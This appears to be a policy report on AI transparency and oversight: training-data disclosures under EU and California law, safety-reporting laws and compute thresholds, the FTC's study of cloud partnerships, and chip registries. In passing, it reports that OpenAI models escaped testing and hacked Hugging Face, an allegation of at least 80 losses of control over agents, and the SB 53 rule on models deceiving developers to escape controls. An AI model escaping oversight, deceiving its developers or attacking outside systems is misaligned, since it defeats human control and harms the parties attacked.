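| Licensed data | Whether the developer has commercial licences, and for what types of content | "Other", with a note that partnerships may include access to archives |
| Other private datasets | Names, but only if already public | No names |
| Crawled data | Crawler, dates, types of content and main domain names | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026; types of site, but no domain names |
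| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic (AI-generated) data | Models that produced it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | A description | Tasks that OpenAI and its suppliers created, some with experienced professionals |
| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Its crawler is designed to obey websites' instructions; filters for illegal material |

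These answers confirm that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on user data, tasks made with professionals and the output of AI models. They don't show whether it used licensed archives, since OpenAI says only that its partnerships may include access to them. They also don't show how much data OpenAI has from each source. Developers report one total on the form for each type of data, such as text, but not the mix of sources, which the European Commission treats as commercially sensitive. The top band for text has no upper limit, so a developer with 12 trillion tokens and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box.

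The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, five years after the crawling period it gives here began. The earlier pages may come from archives that someone else collected.

The biggest gap is the missing domain names. According to a footnote in the Commission's notice, the form requires developers to list the top 10 percent of all domains crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names. But the notice's main text calls for "a summarised narrative form", and developers seem to have taken that as permission to omit the names. OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro mentions educational, government, legal and research websites. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement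 day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had said which websites it crawled. Most also named Common Crawl without saying which version. Because new versions come out regularly, readers can't look up which pages those developers had.

Two of the lab's researchers, at Trinity College Dublin, and a colleague at Mozilla had developed a way to grade these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the form into 242 items and scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, with more weight for important items such as data sources. A summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand them). The researchers worked from the documents and couldn't inspect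 the training data, so a high grade doesn't prove that an answer is true.

A search in January 2026 found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary it found was for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. That summary answered every question, explicitly labelled those that didn't apply, and got full marks for its account of public datasets. It received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

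The worst was a document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and the questions on user data were missing. Blankvoort and colleagues were not certain that Microsoft meant this document to be its legal summary, but it followed much the same structure and they found no other.

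The leading developers have since published summaries, most of them mediocre. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. The lab thinks another 46 models should have a summary and don't, though that count is preliminary. Some of the 46 may not need their own, because one summary can cover later versions of a model. But the list includes no models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba, and the lab has found no summaries from those developers. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

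### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data but provides no official form for doing so. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed data and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. But it requires only a "high-level summary", and the leading developers have published very general ones.

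OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It names no dataset, website or supplier. According to the summary, the data comes from public sources, partners, users, trainers and AI, amounts to "trillions of tokens", and may include copyrighted material and personal information. Almost anyone familiar with the industry would already have known this.

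No leading developer has published a clearly useful disclosure under AB 2013. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks Anthropic's may be the best because it is the longest and in many ways the most detailed. It divides the data into text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data. It doesn't mention audio, although users can talk to Claude. It gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", yet Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. It refers readers to the documents Anthropic publishes with each model for the dates of collection, but Johnston found no such dates in the one for Claude Opus 4.7.

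These early examples may influence what other companies publish. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to have been waiting to see what the largest developers did and would probably base their own disclosures on those of the largest.

xAI has published a disclosure but is also suing to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the requirements are too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection, and thought xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. PPC Land reports that he found the property claim too abstract. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge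 to that ruling on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had published no decision by 28 November. Developers still have to comply in the meantime, and no court has made a final ruling on the constitutional claims.

### Audits, licences and lawsuits

Researchers can also start with the data and then look at which developers could have collected it. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined about 14,000 websites whose pages appear in widely used public training datasets. It checked each site's terms of use and its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had barred crawlers from collecting about 5 percent of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and more than a quarter of the text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources. A company that copied those pages earlier may therefore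 have data that a newcomer can't collect with permission. But audits like this examine public datasets and websites' rules, so they can't establish which pages a particular developer copied or used.

News of a licensing deal at least identifies a supplier. For example, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel cited the company's contract with the Associated Press to California legislators. But a contract's existence doesn't show how much material the developer received, whether a rival can license the same archive, or whether the developer trained a model on any of it. OpenAI describes its partnerships as covering the right to display content in its products as well as access to private archives. Outsiders know little about what such deals cost, and they won't find out from the EU form, which requires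 very little information about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders already know what they agreed to.

Lawsuits have revealed much more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books. Johnston recounts that the litigation exposed three collections of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had also hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" and scan paper copies, destroying them in the process. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated collections. The downloads alone don't show which versions of Claude were trained on which books.

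Anthropic's California disclosure mentions none of the three collections, even though they were already public knowledge and the law covers models released since 2022. It states that the data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" and lists the web and commercial suppliers as the main sources. Johnston points out that the disclosure also omits the scanned books, unless an outside company scanned them under contract.

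Companies can give incomplete answers in court as well. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it used for training. The judge said the likelihood that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The plaintiffs could at least challenge the figure before a judge. A reader who doubts an EU summary can complain to the AI Office, but it will not check whether a developer used particular works.

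Court records cover only the companies that someone had a reason to sue and the kinds of data that plaintiffs own, such as books and news articles. A copyright lawsuit is unlikely to produce a list of the tasks that a developer bought from engineers. The evidence also arrives years after the training, and a settlement can end the search for more. Some lawsuits have so far produced only allegations. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping comments from its site, and Anthropic's EU summary doesn't help settle the matter because it names no domains.

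### The case for secrecy

xAI's argument, as Popular AI describes it, is that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect for their own models. There is something to this. Finding out which data improves a model takes expensive experiments, and a competitor who saw the list could skip some of them. California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

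Developers and some of their critics also object that detailed disclosure is impractical. A separate California bill, AB 412, would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information needed to do this often doesn't exist. Copyright covers almost everything people write, whether or not they register it, and a web page rarely comes with a reliable record of who owns each part. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI's counsel opposed requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the data.

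Impracticality is a much stronger argument against a list of works than against a list of websites. A crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so a developer should be able to count pages by domain. Rivals would learn little from the largest public sites on the list, since they probably crawl those sites too. Site owners could also use the list to work out whom to sue, which may worry developers more than anything a competitor could learn.

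The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces a brief supporting the California law, replies more broadly that a few large companies control the information about systems that are becoming part of everyday life online, and that people need some of it to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Developers could give the more sensitive details to a public body in confidence. That would keep those details from competitors and be enough for monitoring, but it wouldn't help an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings.

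### Whether anyone can rank developers by their data

None of this evidence supports a ranking of developers by the data they hold. The closest thing to a common dataset is *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, which collects the EU summaries in one table because no official registry exists. It also converts the size bands into numbers, which makes them easier to sort but doesn't show differences within a band. Two developers in the top band get the same number even if one has ten times as much text.

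Existing rankings measure openness. IBM came first in the transparency index because it described its resources well, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus got better grades than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same reason. Neither result is evidence that IBM or the Swiss AI Initiative has more or better data than OpenAI.

Some developers can train on data that rivals could not collect by crawling the web. OpenAI has conversations in ChatGPT, Anthropic has conversations with Claude, and Google has its search data. Having access to this data doesn't establish how much it improves a model. A developer can investigate that by training two small models, one with a dataset and one without, and comparing them. Neither the EU form nor the California law requires developers to report the results.

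## Reports that the law requires from developers

The European and Californian laws on training data require developers to publish information about that data. Other laws require them to report to a public authority, which may keep most of what they report secret. These laws are mainly about safety, so the reports deal more with a model's risks than with who has the chips. The main exception was a US executive order that also required companies to report the location and power of their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in 2025.

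### The parts of a reporting duty

Lawmakers who require reports must decide who reports, what triggers a report, what it contains, who receives it and how much of it the public sees. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone designed a voluntary scheme that would have collected much of what outsiders now estimate. For each new model above some level of compute or capability, a developer would tell the British government how many operations and chip-hours the training took, how many chips of which type it used, where they were and which company provided them. The developer would also report the results of its capability tests. The first version of the report would ideally arrive at least a month before training began, and only a few trusted officials would see the full report.

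*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Only governments would receive information about compute, data and training methods. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about risks, accidents and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they contributed reports of their own.

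The main laws differ on almost every one of these choices:

| Law | What triggers it | What developers report | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | A model over 10^26 operations, or a cluster over 10^20 operations a second | Training activities, safety tests, location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A model over 10^25 operations | That a model has passed the threshold or will pass it | European Commission | In force since August 2025 |
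| California's SB 53 | A model over 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Safety policies, new models, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the state's emergency office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Safety policies and incidents | The public and a new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
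| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A model of at least 10^26 operations | Results of risk assessments and safety measures | Science ministry | In force since January 2026 |

### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

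Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed with 8-bit arithmetic, and about 100,000 with 16-bit. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at peak speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of peak. The government would therefore usually have known about a cluster that could train a reportable model before anyone used it to train one.

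These reports would have given officials directly the information that Epoch AI now infers from cooling units and permits. Google's Omaha campus, with an estimated 199,000 H100 equivalents, is at about four times the threshold if its buildings count as one cluster. The reports on clusters would have identified owners better than users, because whoever held the hardware had to report it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order into a regular survey. Anyone planning a large training run or cluster within the next six months would have had to report every quarter. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The White House had said a year earlier that it was already compelling developers to report safety test results, but the government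 did not publish them.

No federal law has replaced the order. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States still has no comprehensive AI statute and that states supply many of the binding rules.

### The European Union and South Korea

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can therefore obtain exact figures for quantities that Epoch only estimates.

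Companies notify the Commission, not the public, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to commercial confidentiality. Being on the list would show little about a model's compute, since the list would include both models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and models trained with 5 × 10^26, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold.

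South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. A developer whose model reaches it has to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A decree adds other conditions, including that the model uses the most advanced technology, so compute alone doesn't determine whether these duties apply. These reports also go to the government, not the public.

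### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, describes this as a high-level report with no prescribed disclosure standards.

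A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

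None of these reports has to state the number of operations, the number of chips or who owns the chips. California uses compute to decide which companies must report, but doesn't require them to disclose how much they used. A report on a model doesn't prove that the model passed 10^26 operations, because a developer can publish the same information voluntarily.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts only if the attack was a catastrophic risk, meaning it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls counts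 only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

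The public has learned little from what developers file with the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries, but gives no count of reports received. Cal OES must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents in January 2027. The law does not require a similar summary of the risks from internal use, and exempts the individual filings from public records requests. So far, the public can read only what developers publish on their own websites, and the leading developers had begun publishing safety frameworks before the law required it.

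New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will publish annual reports. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has not yet required any reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, counts Illinois as a third state to enact a law on frontier models.

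### What a compute threshold still catches

These laws use training compute to identify the most capable models. Jared Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests that the higher threshold misses many of the most capable models. Epoch's estimates for older models also suggest this. It estimates that Grok 4 is over 10^26, while GPT-5 is below that but over the EU's lower threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are below both thresholds, although they scored within four points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index.

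The effect in California depends on whether a company has trained even one model above the threshold. That makes the company a frontier developer, but most of its duties then apply only to the models above the threshold. Protection for whistleblowers is broader, covering specified safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the law works like this:

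| Models the company has trained | Required reports on new models | Required reports on incidents and internal use | Whistleblower protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under 10^26 | None | None | None |
| One over, the rest under | Only for the one over | Only for the one over | Covers dangers from all its models |
| All over | For all | For all | Covers dangers from all its models |

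If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, it must publish a safety framework and a report on that model, but it could legally release models below the threshold without a report. If it has trained none, the law doesn't apply to it. Vladimir Nesov, the independent estimator, thinks several of Anthropic's strongest models probably passed the threshold, which would put the company in the middle row.

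The EU's threshold applies to each model separately. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations requires a notification in Europe but no report in California, whatever else its developer has trained. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, based on its capabilities, number of users and other evidence. South Korea's rule also applies to each model separately, so a developer has no duty under it if all its models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

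The rules for counting operations matter when a model is close to the threshold. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and given another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. But if the developer makes two models from that base and uses another 1.5 × 10^25 on each, both total 9.5 × 10^25 and neither is covered, although the developer has used the same number of operations overall. Experiments that never become part of a model don't seem to count.

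The EU also counts compute used to generate artificial training data. California's law doesn't mention this compute, so whether it counts is open to dispute. A developer could use a lot of compute to have a large model write training examples, then train a smaller model on them with relatively few operations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed tried to deal with a similar problem by covering some models trained to imitate a frontier model, even if training them took much less compute.

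Outsiders can rarely check whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Nesov's revised estimate moved the Claude Opus 4 models from three times California's threshold to about 25 percent below it. An error of that size changes the conclusion about whether a legal duty exists, though it would hardly matter in a chart of industry trends.

Fixed thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about 15 months later. The developer would then not have to report in California and would be right at the European threshold.

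A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more small companies. On H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $1.70 an hour, that costs $12 million, which a start-up could afford, compared with about $120 million for 10^26. California's revenue test could still exempt the start-up from the heavier duties, but revenue is also an imperfect measure, because a new company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything.

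A law could instead require any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research to report on all of its models. Anthropic's compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, far above any plausible limit. Auditors can also check spending more easily than outsiders can count operations. But this law would still miss a cheap but capable model from a small developer. The revoked American order required companies to report clusters, and that duty would have continued to apply however efficiently they trained their models.

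By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how the state is implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's law closely copies California's, which suggests that they are right.

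### What the Federal Trade Commission learned by asking

A government can avoid the problem of thresholds by naming the companies it wants answers from. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It asked about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC puts total investment in the three partnerships at more than $20 billion.

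The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it compel written answers without alleging that anyone has broken the law. It demanded the contracts, the companies' reasons for the deals, and evidence of how much influence the partners had over each other. It also demanded internal documents on competition, prices, exclusive rights and the supply of compute. The companies provided information through September 2024. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), expressly does not assess whether anyone acted illegally.

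Some terms were already public. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, and Microsoft had announced that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. One cloud company had claimed publicly that its investment and the developer's spending commitment were separate decisions made by separate teams. But in the internal documents, more than one company seemed to treat investments and cloud spending as linked, and one listed a large commitment to buy its cloud services as its first reason for a partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little by building data centers for its partner, because it could use the chips itself or rent them to someone else if the partner ran out of money.

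The documents also showed who was getting scarce chips. Some developers received significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Such documents are better evidence than a list of chip owners that the partnerships may affect other developers' access to compute.

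The FTC found that at least one cloud company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. Another cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly. At least one developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products. A developer's access to data can therefore depend on contracts that would not show up in a count of its web pages or a list of its own products.

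The findings on control were the most specific. At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions by the developer it partnered with. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. One cloud company could see how many customers its partner developer had and how the developer's revenue changed each week. At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, and a company described these employees as the main way of transferring technical knowledge. A cloud company can thus influence a developer, and learn how to compete with it, without owning a majority of its shares.

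Readers often can't tell which companies these findings describe, because the FTC anonymised or aggregated commercial secrets. It studied only two developers, so "at least one" could mean OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The FTC also redacted the exact discounts, which would have helped in estimating how many chips each developer used. Epoch estimates chip numbers from spending, so if the actual price was 20 percent lower than it assumed, the same spending would cover 25 percent more chips.

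The published findings establish that such terms existed, but not how they affected competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by another commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. He called that section speculation from a quick study of only three partnerships and advised readers to skip it or treat it with great scepticism. The staff had written that analysing the effects was beyond the report's scope. His objection doesn't apply to the contract terms, which the staff took from the companies' documents.

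The findings are also more than two years old. OpenAI now rents computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic rents it from SpaceX, so the balance of power in these partnerships has probably changed. The FTC could repeat the study, since section 6(b) allows it to demand annual reports, and its studies of the tobacco industry continued for decades. An earlier study under its section 6 powers found 616 acquisitions by five large technology companies that merger rules had not required them to report. Repeating the study of AI partnerships could reveal what the threshold-based laws miss.

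### Cost, secrecy and the capacity to use reports

Reporting takes time, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may lack the staff to do it well. This objection is weak when the duty covers only a few large developers and asks for information they already have. Developers know how much compute they use, for example, because they have to plan it before a training run and pay for it afterwards. California also lets companies include the required information in documents they already publish about their models.

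Duplicate reporting is a more serious problem. A developer may have to report to the EU, South Korea and several American states, each with its own definitions and deadlines. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that redundant requests could reduce the amount and quality of the information companies share. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, but only if such a rule exists.

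Companies also worry that officials will leak their secrets. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest that developers could give details of training to governments alone and share only safety information more widely. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. These protections make it easier for companies to be candid with officials, but they also mean that a law can give a government much better information while leaving the public almost as dependent on estimates as before.

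Publishing industry totals is a possible compromise, but it works less well when there are few companies. If two developers have most of the compute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at the other's. Removing names from incident reports has the same problem, since many people would recognise a description of the Hugging Face hack.

A duty to report test results could discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities. Mulani and Whittlestone, and also Kolt and colleagues, suggest protecting companies from some of the legal liability their reports might create. That would encourage disclosure, but lawmakers would have to word the protection so that a company could not escape responsibility for harm simply by reporting the danger first.

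Governments also need staff who can understand the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that a policy manager and two technical experts could run their British pilot. The abandoned American rule could have produced up to 60 reports a year, from 15 companies reporting every quarter. Two experts would have had a little over a week for each. That might be enough to follow trends and notice missing answers, but not to investigate a company in depth. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to assess Anthropic alone. California's emergency office must review developers' incident reports, but it only has to receive and protect their summaries of internal risks, not analyse them.

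Cloud companies could help officials check the compute figures that developers report. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies can already measure how much compute a customer uses and could probably tell training from inference without seeing the customer's code or data. They could not normally confirm what data the customer trained on. The 2023 order directed the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Extending this to American customers would give officials a second source for developers' compute figures. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in and compete with the developers they would be checking, and Google would be checking its own reports for models it trains on its own chips.

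## What changes when information is gathered to enforce a rule

The FTC's study of AI partnerships did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, so it could report that "at least one" contract contained a certain term without naming the companies. To block one of those partnerships, the FTC would have had to name the companies, show how the term affected competition, and answer their lawyers' arguments.

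*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three ways compute can help governments. Visibility means understanding who develops and uses AI, and how. Allocation means changing who has AI capabilities, for example by giving universities time on a public supercomputer or stopping chip exports to a rival country. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a law or a norm.

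Visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap. A cloud company that cuts off a customer for ignoring safety rules is using allocation to enforce those rules. Visibility also covers more than monitoring, because it includes information gathered to catch violations. A court needs such information before it can penalise a reckless training run.

### How the two activities differ

| | Monitoring | Enforcement |
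|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What is happening, and how is it changing? | Did this party break this rule? |
| Unit examined | An industry, a country or a company's total | One company, model, customer or shipment |
| Tolerated error | Large, if its size is known | Small, especially near the legal limit |
| Standard of proof | A best estimate with a range | Set by law, such as "beyond reasonable doubt" for a crime |
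| Legal powers | Often none, sometimes compulsory questions | Demands for records, inspections, tests, fines and bans |
| Subject's incentive to mislead | To protect secrets or impress investors | The same, and to avoid a penalty |

An error rate that is acceptable for statistics can be too high for enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others. A statistician who knows the error rate can recover the true number of training jobs from the 590 flags: (590 − 500) ÷ 0.9 = 100. But an inspector who made an accusation over every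 flag would be wrong about five times out of six.

The standard of proof matters in the case California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times during testing. A researcher tracking accidents across the industry could record that number as an allegation, but the state needs evidence about particular incidents, each of which OpenAI can contest.

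Errors in monitoring can do harm. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for the United States to build more missiles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that uncertainty about rivals' compute could have a similar effect.

### From a national total to one shipment

Epoch's estimate that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It is still good enough to show a government that its export controls are being evaded. But it isn't enough to convict anyone, because it doesn't identify a seller, a buyer or a chip.

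Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China's total and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. These 4.5 million hardly affect a ranking of the largest owners, but they matter a great deal to anyone enforcing a ban on large training runs, since 1 percent of them could perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

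An investigator tracing a single shipment wants to know who ordered the chips, who built them into servers, who carried them and who unpacked them. The evidence consists of invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers and messages between the people involved. Under American law, a criminal conviction for breaking export controls also requires proof that the seller did so wilfully, but the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving intent and on a lower standard of proof.

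Ansari points out that export controls assume officials can check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred buyers from renting the same computing power online, but the controls themselves don't provide these abilities. A prosecutor would have to find out where the roughly 50,000 GPUs missing in the Megaspeed case went, whereas Epoch could allow for them without knowing.

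An international chip registry would make enforcement easier. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip, and auditors could check the records against the chips. If a chip turned up in the wrong place, auditors could use its identifier to find the last registered owner. Secret production would be a minor problem because advanced chip factories are so hard to build. But in 2024 it was still unclear how to give every chip a cheap identifier that smugglers couldn't remove or copy.

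The main objections concern privacy and government power. A registry that helps convict smugglers also shows a government who has computing power, and an oppressive government could use it against, say, a newspaper or an opposition party. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to certain chips or to large quantities, which few private individuals buy. Governments already collect similar information. They record border crossings, and American businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

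Those limits would protect most individuals but do little about the concentration of power, because the largest owners would still be on the list. Officials who knew where these owners kept their chips could pressure any of them, especially if the officials could also switch the chips off. The data would also attract spies, and an employee who left the regulator for a developer would bring knowledge of that developer's rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects better against one rogue government than against several that agree with one another.

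### Identity checks on cloud customers

A buyer barred from buying chips may still be able to rent them through a cloud company. The company can cut off that access at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has been exported. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States copy a rule from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer using more than a certain amount of compute, keep records, report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service to those the government had barred. Egan and Heim preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they feared would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own capacity.

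Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into an approximate number of operations. If the government only wanted to know how fast large-scale training was growing, the companies could report totals without naming customers. Enforcing a ban requires knowing who is behind each account, including who owns the company that opened it, and a mistaken match could cut off an innocent business from its computing power.

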